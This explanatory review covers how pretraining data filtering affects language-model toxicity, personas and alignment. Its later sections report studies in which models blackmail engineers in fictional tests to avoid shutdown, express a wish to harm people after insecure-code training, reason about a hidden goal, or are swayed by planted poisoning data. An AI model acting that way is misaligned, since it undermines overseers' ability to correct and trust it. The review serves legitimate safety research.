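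In FineWeb-Edu, by contrast, the share of adult text rounds to zero (at most 15 million tokens out of 30 billion), and the share of health pages more than doubles. Unlike C4's word list, a classifier that scores educational value can apparently distinguish a sexual-health clinic's site from a pornographic one, at least when it keeps only the top 15% of the text, as it did here. DCLM-fasttext keeps slightly more adult text than a random sample would, nearly three times as much creative writing, and more comment sections, where insults are common.

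The domain shares describe FineWeb-Edu's selection better than DCLM-fasttext's. Wettig and colleagues trained models on the mix of domains that each classifier selects, but chose pages at random within each domain. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain in accuracy but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. Most of DCLM-fasttext's benefit therefore comes from choosing particular pages within each domain. The adult pages it selects are the ones that read most like a chatbot's answers, and they could be quite different from typical adult pages, whether safer or more harmful.

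Developers sometimes blend FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, found that text from FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on MMLU and other educational tests, while text from DCLM did better on HellaSwag and a test of common sense. After trying several ratios, its developers settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. If Wettig and colleagues' shares carried over, about 0.5% of that blend would be adult text (0.4 × 1.3%). Because the developers chose the ratio by benchmark scores, a different set of benchmarks could have changed the share of adult text.

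### Style and substance

The adult topic covers only one kind of unwanted text. A racist essay or a guide to defrauding pensioners belongs under Politics or Finance, and a quality classifier might give either one a high score if it is well written.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much these classifiers respond to style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and not the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. A common rule keeps pages that score at least 3, and about 6% of the rewritten pages passed it although their originals had scored 2 or less. Two similar classifiers from NVIDIA let through 5% and 7%. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

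Part of the problem is the labels the classifier learned from. Human raters scored 100 pages using the same instructions as the language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. They warn that someone could exploit the weakness to get propaganda into training data. They didn't test harmful pages separately, but there is no obvious reason why a classifier that rewards an encyclopedic tone would penalise harmful content written in that tone.

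Some developers nevertheless treat a quality filter as a substitute for a safety filter. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model from Switzerland, describes a toxicity filter that its developers did not apply to FineWeb-Edu or to DCLM-Edu, which was made by running the same educational classifier over DCLM. They considered both sets already filtered because the prompt behind the classifier selects educational pages. The adult share of zero reported by Wettig and colleagues supports this decision for pornography, but only partly, because the Apertus developers also used a looser version of FineWeb-Edu that accepts pages scoring 2. The adult share is not evidence about hateful or fraudulent text.

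### Does a quality filter remove toxic sentences?

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether quality filters remove toxic text. They trained two simple quality classifiers like the one for GPT-3. One used 50,000 Wikipedia documents as examples of good text, and the other used 50,000 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. They applied both to their Common Crawl text about named people, and counted a sentence as toxic if any of their word lists or toxicity classifiers flagged it.

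The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the toxic ones. The WebText-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the toxic ones. In both cases a toxic sentence was more likely to survive than an average one, so the toxic share of the remaining text went up:

new toxic share = old toxic share × (fraction of toxic sentences kept ÷ fraction of all sentences kept).

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences and 10 of them are toxic.

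| | Sentences left | Toxic sentences left | Toxic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% |
| Wikipedia-based filter | 850 | 9.05 | 1.06% |
| WebText-based filter | 550 | 6.93 | 1.26% |

The filters do remove some toxic sentences. But developers usually train for a fixed number of tokens and fill the gap with more text of the kind they kept, so the share matters more than the count. A model that reads 100 billion tokens would get about a quarter more toxic text after the WebText-based filter than without it. (The 90.5% comes from the paper's table. Its running text gives 93.5%, which would put the toxic share at 1.10%.)

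Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality "is not a proxy of safety". Their evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the test defines toxic. The obscene-word list that C4 uses flagged between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions of people, depending on the group, while every toxicity classifier flagged less than 1%. Most of the "toxic" sentences therefore probably come from the word list. Its most frequent match is "dick", which is also a man's name, so a Wikipedia-like sentence about Dick Cheney would count as a toxic sentence that the quality filter failed to remove.

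This means that the rise from 1.00% to 1.26% could be partly or wholly an artefact. Even so, quality filters would clean a corpus only if they removed toxic sentences at a clearly higher rate than others, and nothing in the results suggests that they do. The filters tested are of an older type than FineWeb-Edu's, which might do better on the same test.

### Models trained with and without a quality filter

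A small change in the toxic share of a corpus may have no effect on the model. Testing this requires training models with and without the filter and comparing what they write. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which is still the main experiment on the question.

The researchers trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing at a time: the age of the text, its sources, or the filter. The text came from a version of C4 without the obscene-word filter, or from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of 22 sources that includes books, research papers and code as well as web pages. Each of these models trained for the same number of steps, covering about 185 billion tokens, whatever the size of the filtered corpus.

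The quality experiments used a classifier that Google had built for its GLaM and PaLM models. It gives each document a score from 0 for text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites to 1 for text that doesn't. Four filters removed C4 documents that scored above a threshold, which ranged from 0.975 (the mildest) to 0.7 (the strictest). An inverse filter removed the documents with the best scores.

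The researchers measured accuracy by training each model further on question answering and testing it on a broad range of question sets. They measured toxic generation in the base models, without this further training, using three tests scored by Perspective. Two tests used openings taken from web pages, one set toxic and the other not, with 25 continuations for each opening. The score on these two tests is the percentage of openings with at least one toxic continuation, which is why the percentages are so high. The third test used short prompts about people of a given gender, race or religion, and its score is the percentage of all continuations that were toxic.

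| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Change in accuracy | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | Identity prompts | Combined change in toxic generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0 | 84.1% | 41.8% | 3.4% | 0 |
| Quality, 0.975 | 91% | +2.5% | 85.4% | 46.0% | 3.8% | +7.3% |
| Quality, 0.95 | 84% | +1.0% | 86.3% | 44.0% | 4.2% | +10.4% |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% | 85.2% | 44.8% | 4.3% | +11.1% |
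| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +0.7% | 86.5% | 44.7% | 4.0% | +9.6% |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1% | 86.3% | 44.3% | 4.1% | +9.7% |

Quality filtering raised accuracy even though it removed text, and the mildest filter helped most. Filtering for quality also increased toxic generation at every threshold. After further training on labelled examples, the model with the strictest quality filter was 1.8% better at identifying toxic text than the unfiltered one, although the mildest filter made no real difference. Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters, by contrast, reduced both toxic generation and the ability to identify toxic text.

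### Why might quality raise toxicity?

Longpre and colleagues found a partial explanation in the text itself. They scored every document in both corpora for quality and toxicity and found little correspondence between the two. Documents with high toxicity scores had better quality scores than documents with low ones. Books were the clearest case. The Pile's books have more profanity and sexual content than its other sources, but they also score well on quality because novels are well edited. A classifier that learned from books will tend to favour similar text. Consistent with this, a model trained on the Pile without its books wrote less toxic text.

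But the generation results come from C4, which consists of web pages and has no separate collection of books. The explanation holds only if the classifier favours web pages that resemble books in this respect, such as online fiction. Longpre and colleagues also found little difference in profanity, toxicity or sexual content between documents with high and low quality scores, so the filter may not have raised the toxic share by much.

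Fluency could be another cause. A model that has read a lot of keyword spam may sometimes answer an abusive opening with a list of product names, which Perspective would score as harmless. A model trained on coherent prose is more likely to continue in the same abusive tone. This difference would raise measured toxicity even if the model had read no more toxic text. None of these studies tested this explanation.

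The inverse filter's results count against both explanations. The filter removed the best-written text, so it should have made the model less toxic if well-edited sex scenes or fluent prose were to blame. Instead, toxic generation rose by 9.7%, about as much as with the ordinary filters. Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence that a single quality score is too crude to explain the behaviour.

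The unfiltered model may have scored low by chance. All five filtered models are compared with it, so an unusually low score would make every filter look harmful, including two that do opposite things. The paper gives some reason to suspect this. It also reports results for unfiltered C4 in its toxicity experiments, where the score on the identity prompts is 3.9% rather than 3.4%. The margins of error are about 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the two figures are compatible, but using 3.9% as the baseline reduces the increase for the four quality filters from 7–11% to roughly 3–6%. The effect is this large because the combined change is close to the average of the relative changes in the three tests, and the identity prompts contribute most of it.

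Quality filtering did not reduce toxic generation in any of the four models, and it may have increased it somewhat. This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper, but it is enough to reject the assumption that training on a corpus that looks cleaner makes a model less toxic.

### Newer evidence

The closest recent studies don't test whether quality filtering makes models safer. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on C4 with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, but it didn't vary a quality filter. Its results support the view that toxic text helps a model represent toxicity.

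*DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora, including several filtered versions of the same sources, to find out how well small models predict which corpus is best for a larger one. It ranked the corpora by average score on ten tests of ability. But the models are public, and they include three training runs per corpus at the largest size, a billion parameters. Running Longpre and colleagues' toxicity prompts on them would repeat their experiment with modern filters and show how much results vary between runs, without any new pretraining.

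In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave these billion-parameter models the same safety training and measured how often each failed to refuse a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt. The choice of corpus explained 49% of the variation between models, with a wide margin of error from 12% to 70%. Another 32% came from differences between pretraining runs on the same corpus, so a study that trains only one model per filter could mistake such differences for an effect of the filter. The results suggest that data selection can affect safety even after safety training, but the 49% covers all the differences between the corpora, not just quality filtering.

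Quality filters may become less common, or at least less strict. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered corpora with larger, more loosely filtered ones and found that the looser ones can produce better models if the model is large enough and trains for long enough. A developer with enough computing power might then relax the filter to gain accuracy. If an educational classifier was the only thing keeping pornography out of the corpus, relaxing it would let pornography back in.

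## How do tutorials, fiction and forum posts shape a model's behaviour?

Quality filters and tuned mixtures can multiply the share of formats such as creative writing and tutorials. These formats differ in the kinds of people they represent as well as in the information they contain. A tutorial writer patiently explains how to do something, forum commenters quarrel, and a novel may include a long speech by a murderer. A model trained to predict all this text has to learn how each of these people writes or speaks, and later prompts or training can lead it to write like any of them.

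### Identifying the document

Suppose a base model receives the start of an online discussion about parking. The next comment could be an insult or a helpful answer, depending on the forum. The best prediction averages over the possibilities:

P(next comment) = sum over kinds of document of P(kind | text so far) × P(next comment | kind, text so far).

Training adjusts a model's weights to make its predictions more accurate, and predictions close to this formula are more accurate than predictions that ignore the kind of document. A model can therefore learn to approximate the formula without developers programming it in.

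Suppose the opening leaves a 30% chance that the forum is hostile and a 70% chance that it is polite. Half of all comments on a hostile forum are insults, compared with 2% on a polite one. The chance that the next comment is an insult is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 16%. If it is an insult, the chance that the forum is hostile rises to 0.15 ÷ 0.164, or about 91%, and the chance that the comment after it is also an insult rises to about 46%.

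Now suppose a filter had removed half of the hostile forums from the training text. The chance of a first insult falls to 10%, but after one insult the chance of another is still 42%. In this example, filtering improves the model's default behaviour more than its behaviour after an abusive opening, because the opening already indicates what kind of document it is.

### The persona selection model

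In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the same idea to characters. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit several earlier writers with the idea. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many "personas", including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly see that character's behaviour. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that occur together in pretraining data. If rude people in the training text also tend to be dishonest, training an assistant to be rude may make it less honest too.

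Part of the evidence comes from unexpected side effects of post-training. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The only obvious connection between the two behaviours is that a programmer who secretly puts security holes in a customer's software is more likely than average to be malicious. Marks and colleagues argue that the training makes the malicious character more probable, along with everything else such a character would do. When the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is not a sign of malice, and training on the same code does not have the wider effect.

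Two other experiments they describe bear more directly on pretraining, because the training text described an assistant without giving examples of its answers. In one, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. In the other, researchers trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding a certain kind of annotation to its code only when someone is evaluating it, and it then behaved that way. A web page about how AI systems behave could therefore affect a model's behaviour even if the page contains no conversation to imitate.

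Researchers looking for personas inside GPT-4o found an internal feature that strongly controls the kind of misbehaviour that training on insecure code produces. The feature also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another group found a direction in models' internal activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

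Fiction seems to be the source of at least one behaviour. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned a need to hide a secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that particular goal.

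Some of this evidence may be biased in the theory's favour because, as Marks and colleagues point out, current tools may find features inherited from pretraining more easily than features that post-training created. The theory is also hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support and strange behaviour can be explained as a bad simulation. For example, models sometimes make mistakes that no person would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Marks and colleagues explain these as failed attempts to simulate a competent person.

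One of their own experiments is harder to explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide its task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's. It assigned 88% probability to "heads" and 1% to "tails". The preference for the more pleasant task appeared in many variants but not in the base model, so post-training had changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's turns.

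Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is, and expect that much longer post-training could weaken it. Pretraining text deserves attention even if only a more modest claim is true, that later prompts and training can still draw on characters from that text.

### Removing one source at a time

If books and forums supply a model with characters, a model trained without those sources should write differently. Longpre and colleagues tested this by sorting the Pile's collections into nine groups, then training one model on everything and nine more, each with a different group left out.

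The scores in the table are roughly percentage changes from the full model, as in the quality experiments, so −6.2 means about 6% less toxic generation, not 6 percentage points less.

| Source removed | What it contains | Share of text | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books | General literature, classics from before 1919, unpublished books | 6.9% | −6.2 | −1.3 |
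| OpenWeb | Pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts | 6.9% | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Common Crawl | Filtered web pages | 26.9% | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Academic | Research papers, mostly in science and philosophy | 12.9% | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| PubMed | Biomedical articles | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Social | Subtitles, chat logs, emails, Hacker News | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Code and maths | Code, programming questions, mathematical problems | 19.1% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
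| Legal | Court filings, judicial opinions, patents | 9.0% | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Wikipedia | English Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 | −0.4 |

Removing books or either collection of web pages reduced toxic generation but made the model worse at recognising toxic text. This fits the Pile's contents, where books and web pages have the most text that Perspective flags. These sources are also the most useful for other purposes. Accuracy on question answering fell by 4.8% without Common Crawl and by 2.7% without books, the two largest drops among the nine removals.

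Common Crawl is almost four times as large as the books collection, but removing it reduced toxic generation only a third as much as removing books did. One reason may be that books are more toxic per page. Another is that every model trained on the same number of tokens, so removing one source raised the shares of the others. Without Common Crawl, books rose from 6.9% of the training text to about 9.4%, which would have offset some of the benefit.

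The individual numbers are less certain than they look in the table. Most of the drop from removing books comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the rate of toxic answers fell from 4.6% to 4.0%. The margins of error on those rates are 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the drop could be chance. Without Wikipedia, the share of harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation rose from 45.4% to 49.4%, which is surprising for such a small source. Wikipedia may supply a neutral style that a model uses when the context is unclear, but only one model was trained per source, so the rise could also be due to an unlucky training run.

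The groups are also defined by source rather than format. "Legal" contains no cookie notices or privacy policies, so its +0.8 is not evidence about boilerplate. "Social" has one discussion site, Hacker News, alongside film subtitles, European Parliament proceedings and emails from the energy company Enron. Its +0.4 is therefore weak evidence about the quarrelsome comment threads that make up much of the web's forum text. Many of those threads were probably in Common Crawl. "Books" mixes fiction with non-fiction. As in the quality experiments, the toxic-generation scores come from small base models.

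### Labelling the source

A developer can label a source instead of removing it. In the parking forum example, a label would identify the kind of document that follows, so the model would have less need to infer it from the text.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's site address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text and trained the model to predict the text but not the address. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens scored as well on ten benchmarks as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

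They then sampled 4,096 passages from each model, either with no prompt or with Wikipedia's address as the prompt, and scored them with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. The address made both models' output less toxic, and the effect was larger for the model trained with labels. Gao and colleagues describe the reduction as "several-fold" compared with ordinary sampling. The effect on the ordinary model suggests that it had already learned to associate Wikipedia's address with a certain kind of writing, perhaps because addresses also occur within web pages.

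Web addresses also affected accuracy. On a test of common-sense questions, the labelled model got 54.7% right with no address, 60.9% after a trivia site's address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A made-up address such as factquizmaster.com also helped, so the model must have been responding to the words in the address and not only to sites it had seen.

A label can therefore let a model learn from a source without adopting its style in everything it writes. But labels can also make output worse, because a user who controls the start of the prompt can name 4chan as easily as Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues also didn't test prompts with abusive openings, which would have made toxic output more likely despite the label. They did one run per setting and did not study how labels interact with post-training, so their results don't show that an assistant would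 be less toxic after post-training.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared labels including the 24 topics and 24 formats of WebOrganizer. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Full page addresses sped up training, but topic and format labels did not. They could not reproduce the benefit that Gao and colleagues found from dropping the addresses at the end of training, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

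Topic and format labels were still useful for steering the output. Fan and colleagues had the model predict the next token twice, once with the label and once without, and then exaggerated the difference:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

The label has no effect at γ = 0, and the model uses it as normal at γ = 1. Values above 1 strengthen its effect, and Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5. A developer could in principle use this to steer the output towards the style of a tutorial or away from that of a comment section. However, Fan and colleagues judged continuations about health and history on qualities such as coherence and correctness, and their main tests did not measure toxicity.

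*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial languages were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short excerpt when their training data had included labels. This could matter for safety if a model trained with labels needs more of a conversation to detect that it is turning abusive, but the experiment did not test that.

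### Tutorials and textbooks

Tutorials give clear steps and contain no insults, which is much how developers want an assistant to write. More tutorials in the mixture might therefore give post-training a better starting point. They might also make a model better at explaining harmful procedures, since instructions for making a weapon have the same structure as instructions for laying a patio. Wettig and colleagues tested their tutorial-heavy mixture for accuracy but not safety, so their results don't show whether either effect occurs.

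The effect of textbook-style pages that developers generate with a language model to supplement web text is also uncertain. These pages contain little abuse, so a model trained mostly on them would have few insults to imitate. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that it might also be poor at recognising insults, although they removed human writing rather than adding synthetic text. A textbook's polite tone does not determine what it teaches, or how an assistant trained on it would behave when the assistant's own interests appear to be at stake.

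### Stories and arguments about AI

The Assistant is an AI system, so text about AI systems may influence its character more than other text does. Much of that text portrays AI unfavourably. Marks and colleagues mention the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, as bad role models. AI safety papers also describe systems that deceive their developers, and forum users discuss both the films and the research.

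In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text from DCLM, and varied only the text about AI. The first model's data had the natural amount. For the second model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and filled the gap with repeated pages from the rest of the corpus. The other two models were trained on all the natural text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems that considered misbehaving and chose not to.

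Several language models wrote the almost 15 million synthetic documents, which included science fiction, film plots, news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. The main results pool these formats, so they don't show whether a story about a trustworthy AI has more effect than a textbook chapter about one.

To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them "misaligned", meaning that the AI would deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against its developers' intentions. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make the new system follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but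 not those in the 1,503 based on textbooks.

The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Natural amount plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Natural amount plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of negative text. One part of the blocklist targeted hostile machines such as HAL 9000, and another targeted discussion of AI in general. Together they flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. The whole topic of Science & Technology makes up only 8.4% of pages selected by the DCLM classifier, so the blocklist probably removed many pages that barely mention AI. The improvement could come from removing frightening stories, or from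 training the model on so little text about AI that it no longer associated the misaligned choice with AI.

Adding negative documents is a cleaner test, and it had a small effect. The share of misaligned answers rose by six percentage points on questions with matching documents and did not rise on the others. The natural text may already contain so many bad examples that adding more makes little difference.

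Adding positive documents had by far the largest effect, and it didn't require removing any text. The documents worked about as well alone as with the blocklist. Tice and colleagues suggest that they help because they show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas filtered text contains few such examples.

#### After post-training

The differences between the models shrank after post-training but did not disappear. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same example conversations and preferences, including a large set of safety examples. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the natural text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with positive documents.

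The model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up behaving better than the one trained only on natural text, though worse than the one trained with positive documents. This result doesn't fit easily with the claim that bad examples produce bad assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. Researchers have raised the same possibility about toxic text.

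Positive documents can be introduced late in base training. Adding 500 million tokens of them in a short final stage led to a misaligned share of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when roughly ten times as many were spread through the whole of pretraining. A developer could therefore add them to an existing base model with little extra training.

Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. The largest drops were on easier reasoning tests. On PIQA, which offers two answers to each question about everyday physical tasks, the score fell from 66% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

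#### A sceptical reading

The drop from 45% to 9% on questions with matching documents looks less impressive given that, for each question, the model had trained on around 2,800 texts in which an AI faced a similar choice and took the approved action. The drop from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents is better evidence, because it shows that the model learned something more general.

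The model may still have learned something shallow. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option form, and a model could answer nearly all of them correctly by learning only that an AI picks the responsible-sounding option. It could follow that rule on a questionnaire and still misbehave during a long task with access to email and files. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that their models aren't capable enough for such tasks. They also found that the positive documents did not protect a model against the side effects of later training on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code. A model that had learned good character more deeply might have resisted those effects better.

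Each version of the corpus had only one full pretraining run, and the published error bars cover different wordings of the questions, not differences between runs. In their work on jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same corpus can differ considerably in safety. This makes the six-point effect of the negative documents especially doubtful. The 25-point gap after post-training is less likely to be due to chance.

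Marks and colleagues cite these results in support of their own theory but do not replicate them. They recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, and report that Anthropic has already done so in a separate stage between pretraining and post-training. The experiments with Pangolin and Llama Nemotron are independent evidence that documents about an assistant can change its behaviour, but they concern narrow habits, such as answering in German, and not its conduct when a lot is at stake.

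### Traits that survive filtering

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to remove unwanted traits from models by deleting the supervised fine-tuning examples that display them, with poor results. Supervised fine-tuning is the part of post-training that uses example answers, often written by another model. Their paper, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, reports that most safety-relevant traits of the Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and this stage together, and not from the reinforcement learning that follows. They caution that this may not hold for other model families.

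Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, posted in June 2026, examines three traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a contrived test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes similar blackmail by models from several companies, which targeted engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down.

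To find where the traits came from, the researchers trained the Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts from the post-training data of Olmo 3, which does not show these traits. They used the same prompts with two different sets of answers. The blackmail and the confusion about dates persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, but largely went away with Olmo's original answers, which two other models had written. These two traits therefore came mainly from the answers, not from the prompts or from pretraining alone.

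The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For confusion about dates, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, even though Gemini's other answers stayed in the data, whereas deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

The difference between replacing and deleting suggests that the remaining examples also contain traces of the trait. When the answers about dates are deleted, the model has to generalise from Gemini's other answers, which apparently lead to the same behaviour. Replacing them with another model's answers gives it different examples to follow. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining answers imply a whole persona or contain milder versions of the trait that a filter doesn't detect. They did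 find that using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, increased blackmail.

Distress, by contrast, decreased when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, whichever model had written the answers. But Gemini's base model still expressed more distress than Olmo's after the same training, which suggests that this difference came from pretraining.

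These are informal results on small datasets. The comparison with Olmo is also weak on blackmail, because Olmo rarely identified the opportunity to blackmail anyone, so its good record may reflect a lack of ability. The findings may not apply to pretraining, since a web page has no prompt to which a developer could simply supply a better answer. Still, they resemble the result of Tice and colleagues, where adding good examples changed behaviour much more than removing bad ones.

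The researchers think Gemini's blackmail comes from a general tendency to play along with fictional scenarios, which is not harmful in itself and leaves no obviously harmful text for a filter to remove.

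## What does removing spam and boilerplate do to a model?

Spam and legal boilerplate are easier to find than a hidden tendency to play along with fiction. Most of this text is dull rather than harmful, but removing it could still make a model safer in three ways. First, models memorise text that many pages repeat, and that text sometimes contains personal data. Second, spam can carry scams and false claims, including text planted to influence models. Third, a model trained on a lot of junk might reason less well and so be worse at recognising harmful requests.

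### Repeated text and memorisation

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word promotional passage about wedding designs that occurs 61,036 times in C4. C4's rule against repetition probably missed it because the rule only covers repeated runs of three sentences, and this passage has two.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" tests the effect of repeated training text by comparing three models with 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained on the original C4 dataset, one on C4 without near-duplicate pages, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Each model then wrote 100,000 samples with no prompt. A token counted as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that occurs word for word in the training text.

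| Training text | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Without near-duplicate pages | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying about tenfold after one pass, and the models were no worse overall at predicting new text.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. If the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies throughout this range, cutting ten copies to five would reduce it to about an eighth, so even an imperfect filter would help a lot. They also found that deduplication reduced the amount of training text a model emits about twentyfold. They tested two of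 the models that Lee and colleagues had trained, so this is a second measurement rather than an independent replication.

Lee and colleagues counted copied slogans and phone numbers the same way, and much of the copied text they looked at was innocuous. So a tenfold drop in copying doesn't show that leaks of personal data also fell tenfold.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested whether personal data can be recovered from a model. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted some documents up to 256 times each. These included invented biographies, with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address, and real cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers then measured how accurately an attacker could use the models to pick a missing detail from a list of candidates. For the larger model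 trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for almost 100% accuracy if the attacker knew the rest of the document. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the person's name, which is probably the more worrying case for privacy.

The same number of copies of a detail had a weaker effect on the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The effect depends on how often the detail occurs relative to the size of the corpus. Removing spam therefore creates a small risk if a developer replaces it by repeating the remaining pages, because any personal details on those pages are repeated too. Replacing the spam with new pages avoids this problem.

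Memorisation also depends on when the model sees the documents. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout training.

Deduplication has limits as a privacy measure. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, and the models still leaked the details. When there were many copies, the larger model was even more likely to reveal details to an attacker who knew only the name. A filter that looks for matching text therefore gives little protection to someone whose details appear on forty differently worded profile pages. Lee and colleagues add that deduplication is not enough for bank passwords and medical records, which they think should never be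 in training data.

Removing low-quality pages may remove some personal data that deduplication misses. Longpre and colleagues found that low-quality documents contain large amounts of personal data, about as much as highly toxic ones. But a spam filter would keep the Pile's books, which contained more personal data than any other source in that dataset.

### False and planted text

A spam page may advertise a fake cure or a fraudulent investment, often in the same words as thousands of other pages. The Hubble biographies, whose subjects were invented, suggest that a model can learn a false claim from very little text. All the inserted documents together made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus. The models' scores on general benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the insertions.

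Knowing an invented person's birthplace is harmless, but planted text can also change how a model behaves. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which manipulating 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to implant false beliefs or make a model deny service. The effects persisted after post-training. Spam and advertising make up 2.2% of the filtered corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, which is 22 times that share. Still, 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens, which is a lot for one person to publish and get past the filters.

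A spam filter would probably stop only careless attempts to plant false claims in a model, because a more careful person can write the claims in fluent prose and reword each copy. Wei and colleagues added their documents after filtering, so they didn't measure how many a filter would have caught.

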